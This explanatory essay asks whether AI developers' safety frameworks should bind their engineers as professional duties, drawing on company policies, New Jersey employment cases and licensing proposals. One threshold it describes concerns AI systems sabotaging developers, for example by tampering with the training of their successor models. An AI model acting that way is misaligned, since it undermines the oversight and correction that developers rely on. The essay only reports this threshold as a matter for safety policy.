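# Should AI Safety Frameworks Bind Developers' Staff as Professional Duties, and What Protection Would Objectors Need?

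## What safety frameworks promise and whom they bind

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from before the 2026 revisions lists twelve developers that had frameworks, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

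AI companies usually write their safety frameworks in terms of what "we" will do. Employees write the evaluations, read the results and sign off the release, but it is an open question what the company's promises require of them. Doctors and licensed engineers have certain personal obligations, whatever their employers order. Safety commitments might bind AI companies' staff in the same way, or bind only the company, or bind nobody in any enforceable sense. No standard work makes the full case for binding staff, so the argument has to draw on medicine, engineering and employment law.

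### What the frameworks contain

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different terms but have much the same basic structure. Each company sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before ordinary precautions stop being enough. Each runs evaluations to test how close a model is to those thresholds, and adds safeguards as it gets closer. The conditions for stopping are the hardest part to state precisely.

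Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. One concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one concerns models that could replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Another covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, such as by tampering with the training of their successors. The last covers automated research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly trace to automation and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much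 progress as two years would at the baseline. If a normal year brings three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the effective scale-up is ninefold, and a doubled pace means 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including one for biology and chemistry and one for cybersecurity. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, 17 April) calls the equivalent thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind promises to monitor for them throughout a model's life, prepare mitigation plans in advance and involve outside parties "where required or appropriate".

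Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement as well as measurement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then unreleased model. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments. Anthropic's research threshold has caused more trouble, and the company concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*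 (2026), which quotes the company's amended share prospectus, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the review came out. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day before the declaration, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic maintains classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), access controls, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and security against model theft. Past the research threshold, it plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for threats, including threats from its own employees. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sorts precautions by stage. Models run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, then employees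 use them internally, and then they are released to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. In its present policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If several rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it "would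 strongly consider pausing". That statement is weaker than it first sounds, though companies do sometimes pause without a detailed rule requiring it. OpenAI describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

All of these are promises by a company, and the documents leave the decisions to its senior leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it affects development and release. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. OpenAI may refer its determinations to an internal Safety Advisory Group, under the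 oversight of a board committee. A Substack commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes Google's governance section as thin and argues that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer individual duties, such as approving deployment decisions, checking major contracts and dealing with reports of noncompliance. These duties come with the post, which the company can redefine. The policy mentions other employees as readers of risk reports (at least 200 of them get the unredacted version), as people who may report a breach, and as possible insider threats. It does not specify what an engineer must personally do or refuse to do.

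Anthropic's response to its own breaches supports the same conclusion. Its page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the framework. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and changed the policy, including by extending the interval between evaluations to six months. It did not mention anyone being at fault. These lapses were small, so they are a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a grave one, but its response is consistent with a document in which only the company has promised anything.

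### Four ways a commitment can bind

The word "binding" covers several arrangements that differ in whom they reach and in what a breach costs.

| Form of commitment | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The company | Customers, investors, the press, outside reviewers | Lost reputation or business |
| Employment contract or staff policy | The employee, and the employer where it has made promises to staff | The employer; sometimes a court or tribunal | Warning, demotion or dismissal; damages if the employer is in breach |
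| Statute | Whoever the law names, often the company | A regulator, a public prosecutor or the courts | Fines or court orders, occasionally prosecution |
| Professional code with discipline | Each member of the profession | A licensing board or professional body | Reprimand, suspension, loss of licence or membership |

The frameworks are mostly public promises. Anthropic describes its own as a "voluntary framework", and the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise presents the company's latest measures as voluntary steps that it hopes to formalize, and proposes legislation alongside them. Outside pressure to keep such promises can be well informed but weak. METR could publish its doubts about the research threshold, but publishing doubts does not halt a training run. A statement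 in a share prospectus carries more legal risk, because investors in the United States can sue over material falsehoods. Those suits would concern only the misdescription, so a company that accurately disclosed a reckless release would have little to fear from them.

Staff policies apply to individuals, and Anthropic has one that bears directly on its framework. In March 2026 it published its rules on reporting noncompliance and on retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming an employee for refusing or reporting. Under the main policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. The company promises to investigate, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and to give the board quarterly updates. The main policy does not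 require employees to report, and it does not specify who would face corrective action.

A company could go further and write the framework into every employment contract. Staff would then owe the company a duty to follow it, which the company could enforce but also waive. If the chief executive told an engineer to skip an evaluation, that duty would give the engineer little basis for refusing, because it is owed only to the employer. This is an inference from how employment duties generally work, and it marks the main practical difference from a professional duty, which a person has as a member of a profession, regardless of the employer's orders or the person's private beliefs.

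A company cannot waive requirements set by statute. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on safety frameworks for their AI rules, but companies keep their legal compliance documents partly separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also addresses Californian law in separate compliance documents. A company could therefore break a promise in its voluntary framework without breaking the law.

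A profession is an occupation whose members share specialised training and answer to common standards of conduct, usually in exchange for public trust and often for the exclusive right to do certain work. A professional code is the set of rules that a profession sets for its members. A licence is official permission to practise, and the threat of losing it makes the code enforceable, because a doctor without a licence cannot simply take the same job at another hospital. An engineer who trains AI models needs no licence, so if her employer dismisses her, a competitor can hire her the following week. Binding AI staff as a medical code binds doctors would therefore take more than a new paragraph in a company's framework, since somebody outside the company would have to write the rules, hear complaints and impose penalties.

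### The engineer asked to approve a release

Consider an engineer whose approval the company wants before it releases a new model. Her case comes in three versions.

In version 1, the launch date is near and an evaluation that the framework requires is unfinished. Her manager asks her to approve the release anyway, and she refuses. This is a duty-based refusal, which means refusing an instruction because carrying it out would breach a professional code, a law or a safety framework. She would have the same reason to refuse even if she were certain that the model was harmless and that the missing test would show nothing. So would a colleague in her position with quite different morals.

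Existing frameworks complicate that case, because a duty-based refusal is only as strong as the text it relies on. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. If the officer rules that the unfinished test was never required, the engineer has only her own reading of the text to set against the official one. A similar question arose in Anthropic's first year under the policy. The company replaced the tasks specified for one evaluation with others that it thought better, and later acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous about whether the change needed a formal amendment. It is unclear whether an engineer who refused to sign at that point would have been upholding the framework or disputing it. OpenAI's requirement of a safety review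 at each stage gives her a firmer rule, but the fullest current account of it is a company post. The published framework dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

In version 2, the company has done everything the framework requires, and the engineer still thinks that releasing the model is wrong. She may share METR's suspicion that a model has crossed a line that the company's officers say it has not, or she may object to anyone releasing a system that powerful. If she refuses, she is making a conscientious objection, which means declining, on grounds of personal conviction, a task that the rules permit or require. Her reasons may be better than her employer's, but the framework gave the decision to other people, they have made it, and a colleague who signs in her place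 breaks no rule.

In version 3, the framework calls for the task the engineer finds wrong. To learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer needs test questions and a way to grade the answers, and a person with the right training may have to write hazardous material. The engineer believes that nobody should produce such material, even for a safety test. Her refusal is again a conscientious objection, but here the framework counts against her. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and if everyone qualified declined, the evaluation would stay unfinished and the colleague asked to approve the release would face version 1. A professional duty to uphold the framework would strengthen the engineer's position over the missing test and weaken it over the hazardous material.

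An engineer who refuses a task settles only that she will not do it herself. In medicine, an objector often has a duty to refer the patient to someone who will provide the service. In AI work, referral could mean reassigning the task to a willing colleague, or escalating the safety concern to a person or body with the power to decide on it. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the public or a designated internal channel. It is separate from refusal, and an engineer can do either without the other.

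Anthropic's internal channel takes reports of potential noncompliance with the policy, so the engineer with the unfinished evaluation can use it and is promised protection if she does. If the company has met every requirement, she has no breach to report. She could still speak publicly, since Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns. But the policy's promise against retaliation covers people who report, and there is no equivalent for an engineer who declines to sign without filing a report.

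## How professional ethics differ from personal conviction

Most employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none. Many states make an exception if the dismissal violates a clear public policy. For an employee who refused an order, conscience alone is not enough to qualify for this exception, so courts have had to decide whether a refusal rests on professional duty or personal conviction. The Supreme Court of New Jersey drew that distinction in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), a case about a doctor who objected to working on a drug.

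### Dr Pierce and the saccharin formula

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose link to cancer was then in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. By late March, apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula. Ortho would next have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people.

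Pierce put her objections in a memorandum, and in May she told her supervisor that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she believed that Ortho was demoting her, and she resigned in June. There had been no trial, so the court assumed in her favor that she had lost her job solely because of the dispute over loperamide.

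In its general ruling, the court held that professionals have a special duty to obey the recognised codes of their professions as well as the law, and that this duty may oblige them to refuse an employer's orders. They can sue for damages if the employer dismisses them for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy". That mandate can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code, but not from an employee's "personal morals".

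Pierce nevertheless lost by six votes to one. She had relied on the oath's promise to do no harm, but the majority considered it too general to forbid laboratory research that could not lead to human tests without the FDA's approval. She had cited no statute and none of the American Medical Association's principles. Asked whether she had thought the formula unsafe, she testified that she did not know and that the question was controversial. She also accepted that her supervisor was entitled to the opposite view. The majority concluded that doctors at Ortho had simply disagreed, and it predicted "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a research project continued.

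The lone dissenter, Justice Pashman, accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial under it. He listed the Declaration of Helsinki (the World Medical Association's rules for research on people), the American Medical Association's research guidelines and the Nuremberg Code, any of which might have supplied the mandate she needed. Her lawyers could hardly have known to plead a specific code, because the court had only just announced the requirement. He doubted the FDA was much of a safeguard, since nothing showed that it would learn of the safer alternative. He also denied that Pierce had claimed a veto. She wanted to keep her job without working on the drug, and Ortho had continued the project by reassigning staff.

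Pashman's point about the veto answers the majority's fear of chaos, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his opinion. If a medical code really forbade the work, it forbade every doctor to do it, and a doctor who took over the work would have breached the code instead. Reassignment resolves a personal objection but doesn't protect the patients whom the code was meant to protect.

The codes he listed also leave much to individual judgment. Under the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should stop if "in his or their judgment" the work may harm the subject. A doctor who stops for that reason is still not just following her private morals, because other doctors can examine her evidence and show that she has misread it. Pierce had judged the risk unnecessary, which might have been enough under some of these codes. But she had declined to say that the formula was harmful, and all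 the codes concerned experiments on people, which Ortho had not yet asked to begin.

### A pharmacist and a nurse

Two years later a pharmacist, Sidney Kalman, did better. He ran the pharmacy inside a Grand Union grocery store in Paramus, New Jersey. In June 1978 his supervisor told him that the pharmacy would close on 4 July while the rest of the store stayed open. Nobody could lock the drug counter off from the rest of the store, and Kalman believed that state rules required a pharmacist on duty whenever the store was open. The supervisor replied that "no one would know", and later claimed that the State Board of Pharmacy had approved the plan. Kalman called the board and learned that it had not. The pharmacy opened on the holiday with another pharmacist on duty, and the company dismissed Kalman the next morning without giving a reason.

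New Jersey's intermediate appeal court, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court, held in *Kalman v. Grand Union Co* (1982) that Kalman was entitled to a trial. State law required a pharmacist on the premises to stop unqualified people from dispensing dangerous drugs and customers from stealing them. Under the American Pharmaceutical Association's code, pharmacists were to expose illegal conduct in their profession. The court described this as a case where "a code of ethics coincides with public policy", and it found that Kalman had acted on his professional obligations rather than his personal values. A jury still had to decide whether the company had dismissed him for that reason.

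Corrine Warthen's case went the other way. She had worked for eleven years as a nurse at a hospital in Toms River, the last three in its kidney dialysis unit. In 1982 her supervisor assigned her to a terminally ill patient who had lost two limbs. Warthen said she had twice had to stop his treatment because he suffered cardiac arrest and severe internal bleeding. She told the head nurse that she had "moral, medical, and philosophical objections" to continuing, and the head nurse reassigned her. When she was assigned to him again in August, she refused again. The patient's doctor explained that the family wanted him kept alive and that he would die without dialysis. Warthen still refused, and the hospital dismissed her.

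In *Warthen v. Toms River Community Memorial Hospital* (1985), Warthen relied on the American Nurses Association's code, which allowed a nurse "personally opposed" to a procedure to refuse it if she gave enough notice for someone else to take over. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, concluded that this passage benefited the nurse but not the public, and that the state's interest in preserving life and patients' right not to have treatment withdrawn against their will clearly outweighed it. The court added that Warthen had acted on her personal morals in any event, since she did not claim to have mentioned the code when she refused. The Supreme Court of New Jersey declined to hear the case in May 1985.

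It seems a little harsh to hold Warthen's choice of words against her, since one of her three objections was medical and a nurse who has watched a treatment cause cardiac arrest has some grounds for doubting it. But the difference between the two codes makes the outcome easier to defend. Kalman's code required him to speak up, while Warthen's allowed her to decline only if she was personally opposed. Other nurses dialysed the patient without breaching any professional rule. An employee who relies on a professional code's right of conscientious objection is therefore still acting on a conviction.

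### What the employee has to show

These decisions amount to a test in stages, and the judge decides the stages about public policy before a jury hears the rest. The employee must first identify a code or other authority that exists independently of her beliefs. She must then show that it expresses public policy. The court in *Pierce* warned that a code "designed to serve only the interests of a profession" would probably fail this requirement, and Warthen's conscience clause did. Finally, the authority must clearly cover the act she refused to perform. The Hippocratic oath is meant to protect patients, but it was too vague about laboratory research to help Pierce.

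If she passes these stages, she must persuade the jury of the facts. New Jersey Courts' *Wrongful Discharge in Violation of a Clear Mandate of Public Policy* (1991, revised 2010) gives judges model instructions on what an employee who refused must prove. She must have had a reasonable basis for believing that the employer was violating the policy, and she must have told an outside authority or taken another step reasonably likely to prevent the violation. The employer must have dismissed her for doing so. A complaint to senior management is ordinarily enough, but one to an immediate supervisor generally is not. An employee who can show only that her dismissal was unfair has no claim.

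New Jersey's legislature built on *Pierce* in 1986 with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. The statute covers employees who object to, or refuse to take part in, something they reasonably believe to be illegal, fraudulent or contrary to a clear public policy on matters such as health and safety. A reasonable belief is protected even if the employee is wrong about the facts. Despite its name, the statute does not protect conscience as such, because the employee must point to a law or policy. Courts have disagreed about how closely that law or policy must govern the employer.

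The Supreme Court of New Jersey set a demanding standard in *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014). Hitesman, a nurse at a nursing home, was alarmed by respiratory and stomach illnesses among patients and staff. He complained to management, then to health officials, and eventually gave partly redacted records to a television station. After the home dismissed him, he sued, relying on the nurses' code, the home's employee handbook and its statement of patients' rights. A jury found in his favour but awarded no damages, and the appeal courts overturned the verdict. The supreme court explained that the code required nurses to report poor care but contained no standard for infection control against which to judge the home. The handbook committed the home to obeying the law, but it also contained nothing specific to infections. The court read Kalman's case narrowly, as one in which the code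 had counted because it supported state pharmacy law.

Three years later the United States Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in *Steven J. Trzaska v. L'Oréal USA, Inc* (2017), applied the same statute more generously. Trzaska ran a team of patent attorneys at a cosmetics company that expected 40 patent applications from them in 2014. He told management that his team would not file applications for products they did not honestly believe to be patentable, because that would breach the professional rules for patent attorneys. L'Oréal twice offered him money to leave and then dismissed him. The trial court rejected his claim because those rules bind lawyers, not cosmetics companies. The appeals court revived it, reasoning that if L'Oréal had pressed its lawyers to disregard their rules, that pressure was itself contrary to public policy. A partly dissenting judge accepted this principle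 but thought Trzaska had described an ordinary quota, not an instruction to break any rule.

The decisions are compatible if one separates the two men's complaints. Hitesman accused the nursing home of poor care, so he needed a standard for care. Trzaska objected to breaking rules that bound him personally, so the lawyers' code was enough. On this reading, one can infer that a code binding only the employee can protect her refusal to breach it, even though it cannot show that her employer has done anything else wrong. But lawyers' codes are unusually strong. Some of the rules Trzaska cited are also federal regulations, and a breach can end a lawyer's career.

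Standards written by an industry can sometimes count as evidence of public policy too. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), New Jersey's supreme court upheld a verdict for a toxicologist who had told managers at Mobil's Japanese subsidiary to reduce the benzene in their petrol or stop selling it. He said one of the managers had put the level at more than 5 per cent. Mobil dismissed him within weeks, and the jury awarded him about $6.9 million. The evidence of public policy included a guideline from the Japanese petroleum industry's association. The court gave the guideline weight because in practice it had much the same effect as government regulation.

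### Why a professional code might bind anyone

The courts assume a code can bind a professional who never agreed to it. Philosophers have offered several explanations of how a job could give someone such duties.

Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes about engineering, thinks professional ethics differ from personal conviction because they rest on what practitioners owe one another. Davis (2009), in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, argues that an engineer cannot know how to act as an engineer without a code of ethics. His main example is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering at the company that made the booster rockets, first recommended against launching. He changed his recommendation after his boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The shuttle broke up shortly after take-off, killing the crew.

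Davis treats a code as an agreement that lets each practitioner rely on the others. An engineer who refuses on her own to approve an unsafe design takes a large risk, because her employer can find someone less careful to approve it. If every engineer follows a code that forbids approval, the employer gains little by replacing her. She can then refuse at less risk to herself, and it would be unfair of her to enjoy that protection while breaking the code. According to Davis, the profession never accepts the defence that an engineer didn't promise to follow the code, because people commit themselves to it when they claim to be engineers.

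This answer works best for an established profession whose name the public already trusts. A person who calls herself a research scientist at an AI company has not obviously claimed to belong to anything with a code. More seriously, an agreement of this kind depends on other people keeping it. If most engineers at rival companies would sign the release, the one who refuses gets none of the protection that was supposed to make it fair to ask her to refuse. Davis gives AI staff a good reason to create a code together, but it is harder to show from his argument that they already have a duty.

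Mutual reliance does not show that an agreement serves the public, since businesses that fix prices also rely on one another. Davis would answer that a profession has to serve a moral ideal, and the courts set a similar condition by insisting on public benefit. Byrne (2000), reviewing the book version of *Thinking Like an Engineer*, thought that appraising engineering through the codes of its various specialties led "perhaps inevitably" to conflicting results. Davis does not think that a profession needs licences. Writing about software engineering, he recommends keeping the writing of a code separate from licensing, and describes a joint committee that had to dissolve after one of the professional bodies behind it withdrew over licensing. On his view, AI staff could adopt a code without waiting for a government to license them, although nobody could then strike them off for breaking it.

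Theories of role morality concern whether taking on a role can create duties that a person would not otherwise have, or cancel duties that she would. A lifeguard must attempt a rescue that a passing swimmer may leave to others. A defence lawyer keeps secrets that most people would feel obliged to reveal. David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) sets out how an appeal to a role must be justified. The lawyer justifies the act by the duty, the duty by the role, and the role by the institution that needs it, so the institution must be good enough to justify the rest.

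The objection to role morality is that it can excuse too much. Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who killed the king. Sanson could describe his work as the duty of his office under any government, but that did not lessen the harm to the people he executed. Applbaum's argument is much stronger against the idea that roles cancel duties than against the idea that they create them. An engineer can acquire a duty to insist on safety tests by accepting a job in which other people depend on her to do so, but she is still responsible for a dangerous release even if it was her job to approve it.

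In "Conscientious Objection in Medicine" (2000), the philosopher of medicine Mark Wicclair argues that the most promising reason for accommodating objectors is respect for their moral integrity. Some beliefs are so central to a person's understanding of herself that acting against them would be a kind of self-betrayal. This explains why an employer might excuse an objector whose reasons it rejects, since it has to respect what the belief means to her but doesn't have to share it.

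But integrity is a poor guide to whether the belief deserves any accommodation. A doctor who sincerely refuses to treat patients of another race may feel the same threat to his sense of himself as a doctor who refuses to take part in an execution. To handle such cases, Wicclair gives an objection significant weight only if it rests on values that correspond to core values of medicine. This excludes the racist doctor's objection, but it makes an objector's protection depend on professional values. It would also be hard to apply in AI development, which has no settled list of core values.

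### The differences that matter at work

Professional duty and personal conviction can lead to the same refusal, but they differ in the grounds the person cites and in what her refusal implies for her colleagues.

| | Professional duty | Personal conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A code, law or other shared standard | The individual's own moral or religious beliefs |
| Scope | Everyone in the role, for the work that the standard covers | One person, for whatever the belief forbids |
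| Who may judge it | Fellow professionals, disciplinary bodies and courts, who can compare the act with the standard | Others may test whether the belief is sincere, but have no agreed way to test whether it is correct |
| Must others comply? | Yes, anyone else in the role would breach the same standard | No, a willing colleague may do the task |

A person may hold a professional duty as a deep conviction. Kalman may well have felt strongly about unguarded drugs, but his case did not depend on it, and an indifferent pharmacist would have had the same obligation. An objector with no professional code to rely on may have separate rights under discrimination law if it protects her kind of belief.

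The last row matters most to a manager deciding what to do next. Giving the task to a willing colleague resolves an objection based on personal conviction. But if an engineer is right that a professional duty forbids the task, they have reason to object to the reassignment as well as to the original order.

### The engineer's three refusals in New Jersey

The engineer asked to approve a model's release would probably lose all three versions of her case in New Jersey. This is an inference from decisions about other occupations, none of which involved AI.

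She comes closest to winning in version 1, where her manager wants her signature although an evaluation required by the safety framework is unfinished. Her position resembles Trzaska's because she is under deadline pressure to certify something she cannot honestly certify. But Trzaska could point to enforceable professional rules, while she has only her employer's framework. Hitesman's failure with the employee handbook is a bad sign for her. It helps if the framework names a particular evaluation, since that makes it more specific than the handbook, but publishing a company policy does not make it public policy. She has a better argument under Mehlman's case if most developers require the same evaluation and regulators in effect rely on it. Even then, the company's power to rewrite its framework would count against her.

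A statute that made the evaluation compulsory would change the result. A recognised professional code would probably change it too if it forbade engineers to approve a release before required safety tests were complete, because it would be meant to protect the public and would cover this act precisely. She would also be safer taking her objection above her manager, since under the jury instructions a complaint to an immediate supervisor is generally not enough. She might be able to do this through Anthropic's internal reporting channel, which can reach an executive.

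In version 2, where the company has met the framework and she objects to the release anyway, she is in much the same position as Pierce, because other qualified people have assessed the risk differently. One part of the reasoning against Pierce would not apply to her. The majority was reassured by the FDA's oversight before any patient received the drug, but the release of an AI model may have no comparable regulator. That makes her worry more urgent than Pierce's, but she still lacks a clear mandate.

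Version 3, in which she refuses to write hazardous material for a safety evaluation, is closest to Warthen's case. She would need to cite the same standard that calls for the work, and her employer could argue that the public is safer if somebody does it. Her claim would be much stronger if a law prohibited her from producing the material. *Pierce* mentions an earlier New Jersey case in which an X-ray technician said her employer had dismissed her for refusing to perform catheterisations, which she could not legally perform. The court let her claim proceed.

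Elsewhere in the United States she might have even less to rely on. When New Jersey's judges surveyed other states in 1980, Alabama had rejected the public-policy exception even for an employee who said she was fired for refusing to falsify medical records. A Colorado nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients' safety had also lost, because the court held that the general principles in the state's nursing statute gave her no right to sue. Those examples are old, and many states have since developed their own rules. In California, where both Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, the courts had already allowed an employee to sue after he refused to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. The state's supreme court later held, in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), that the public policy must come from the constitution or a statute, and it added regulations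 in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). A code that AI engineers wrote for themselves would probably need support from one of those sources to protect a Californian who refused to sign.

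## The case for binding staff as members of a profession

Even if no court would enforce it, a code of conduct could help an engineer who refuses a task, because it might change how her colleagues respond. Refusing achieved little in the New Jersey medical cases. Ortho kept developing its drug after Dr Pierce left the project, and other nurses dialysed the patient whom Corrine Warthen would not treat. The main argument for giving AI staff professional duties is that a shared code would make an objector's replacements refuse as well.

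### The developer who refuses alone

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) imagine a company building a tool to guide hiring decisions. Its developers find that the tool discriminates against minorities and that correcting it may make the product perform worse. They tell management, which may ignore them or even threaten to replace them. The three researchers generalised the example from conversations with developers who approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs. Some developers therefore do face this problem, but these conversations do not show how common it is.

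Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals would lose so much by doing so that they don't. The developer shares society's interest in ethical AI, but her first concern is to keep her job. Her employer wants profits and has to survive against competitors. If she refuses to finish the tool, she puts her job at risk and the company finds somebody else to finish it.

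If a code bound every qualified developer, a company would gain little by dismissing one who refuses unethical work, because the replacement would have the same duty to refuse. Michael Davis makes much the same argument about engineers in general. Strümke and colleagues extend it to competition between companies. They argue that no company wants to be the only one paying for ethical development, but if none can hire people to do the unethical version, none can use it to get ahead. They think laws are necessary too, but expect legislation to lag behind the technology and companies to search for loopholes.

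Their proposal is modelled on medicine. Anyone developing a medium- or high-risk AI system would need a licence, and could lose it for unethical work, even work an employer had ordered. National organisations would keep registers of developers and would write and revise the ethical code. Professional societies would provide ethics education with continuing accreditation, but individual developers would not need formal training in ethical method because they could rely on the code. Putting ethicists into development teams would not be enough, since an ethicist on the company's payroll faces the same dilemma as other employees.

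Medicine may not support the argument as well as Strümke and colleagues suggest. They write that doctors can refuse unethical work "without the fear of repercussions", but concede in a footnote that the system isn't foolproof. Pierce's profession had several codes on research, but they did not stop Ortho's project. Under a shared code, an objector's replacement will also refuse only if they interpret the code the same way. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt also doubts that AI development is enough like medicine for medicine's methods to transfer.

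### How many colleagues have to refuse

Suppose any one of five qualified people could do a task alone, and a manager asks each in turn until somebody agrees. If each person refuses independently with probability *p*, the chance that all five refuse and block the task is *p*⁵. Tripling *p* from 0.3 to 0.9 makes a block 243 times as likely, raising the chance from about 0.24% to about 59%.

The first person the manager asks risks her career by refusing, and her refusal stops the work only if the other four refuse too. The chance of that is 0.8% without a shared code and 66% with one.

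The result also depends on how many people the task needs and how many could do it.

| Who is needed for the task | Chance of a block if each refuses with probability 0.3 | Chance of a block if each refuses with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 5 people | 0.2% | 59% |
| Any three of 5 people | 16% | 99% |
| All 5 people | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| Any one of 20 people | Practically zero | 12% |

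A company can most easily get around a professional code when a task needs only one willing person, such as signing off a release. A code would have more effect on work that needs most of a small team, such as a specialised weapons evaluation. Even a strong code will often fail to stop a company that can recruit from a large pool.

All these figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues see the same evidence and read the same rules. Suppose one breach in three is so plain that each person refuses with probability 0.9, and nobody refuses the rest. The average probability of refusal is still 0.3, but refusals now block about 20% of the tasks instead of 0.2%. A clear code could therefore help by getting colleagues to refuse the same things.

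Fear can also spread through a team. If each of five people has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 59%. If the company dismisses the first to refuse and each of the others then has only a 60% chance of refusing, that figure falls to 12%. Managers also have some control over who is in the group. Replacing one of the original five with someone who refuses only 30% of the time lowers the chance that all five refuse from 59% to 20%. The replacement could also be an AI model, which no professional body could strike off. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace its entire research staff.

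Nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI company, and experiments on whether codes affect developers' decisions do not provide them. Nor should every refusal succeed. If only five people can write the hazardous material for a weapons evaluation, and each independently refuses with probability 0.9, then 59% of the time all five will refuse and the company will be unable to run a test that its safety framework requires. A useful code would make staff more likely to refuse to skip the test without making them more likely to refuse to run it. A general oath to do no harm would not distinguish between the two.

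### Licences and lawsuits

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes a more detailed licensing scheme, which would require engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. They would need standardised training and proof of competence, and would have to follow technical and ethical standards. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma cites psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts worked on for six years, as an example of the level of detail she has in mind.

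Engineers would also be liable for malpractice, which means failing to show the care customary among competent members of the profession. People harmed by a product could sue the engineer even if they had never hired her, and no contract could take away that right. Sharma expects this liability to protect engineers from their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients in a day if the extra load would make her care so poor that it amounted to malpractice. Similarly, if the profession prohibited its members from making highly capable models freely available, Meta could not force its engineers to do it. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them their own reason not to push staff into malpractice.

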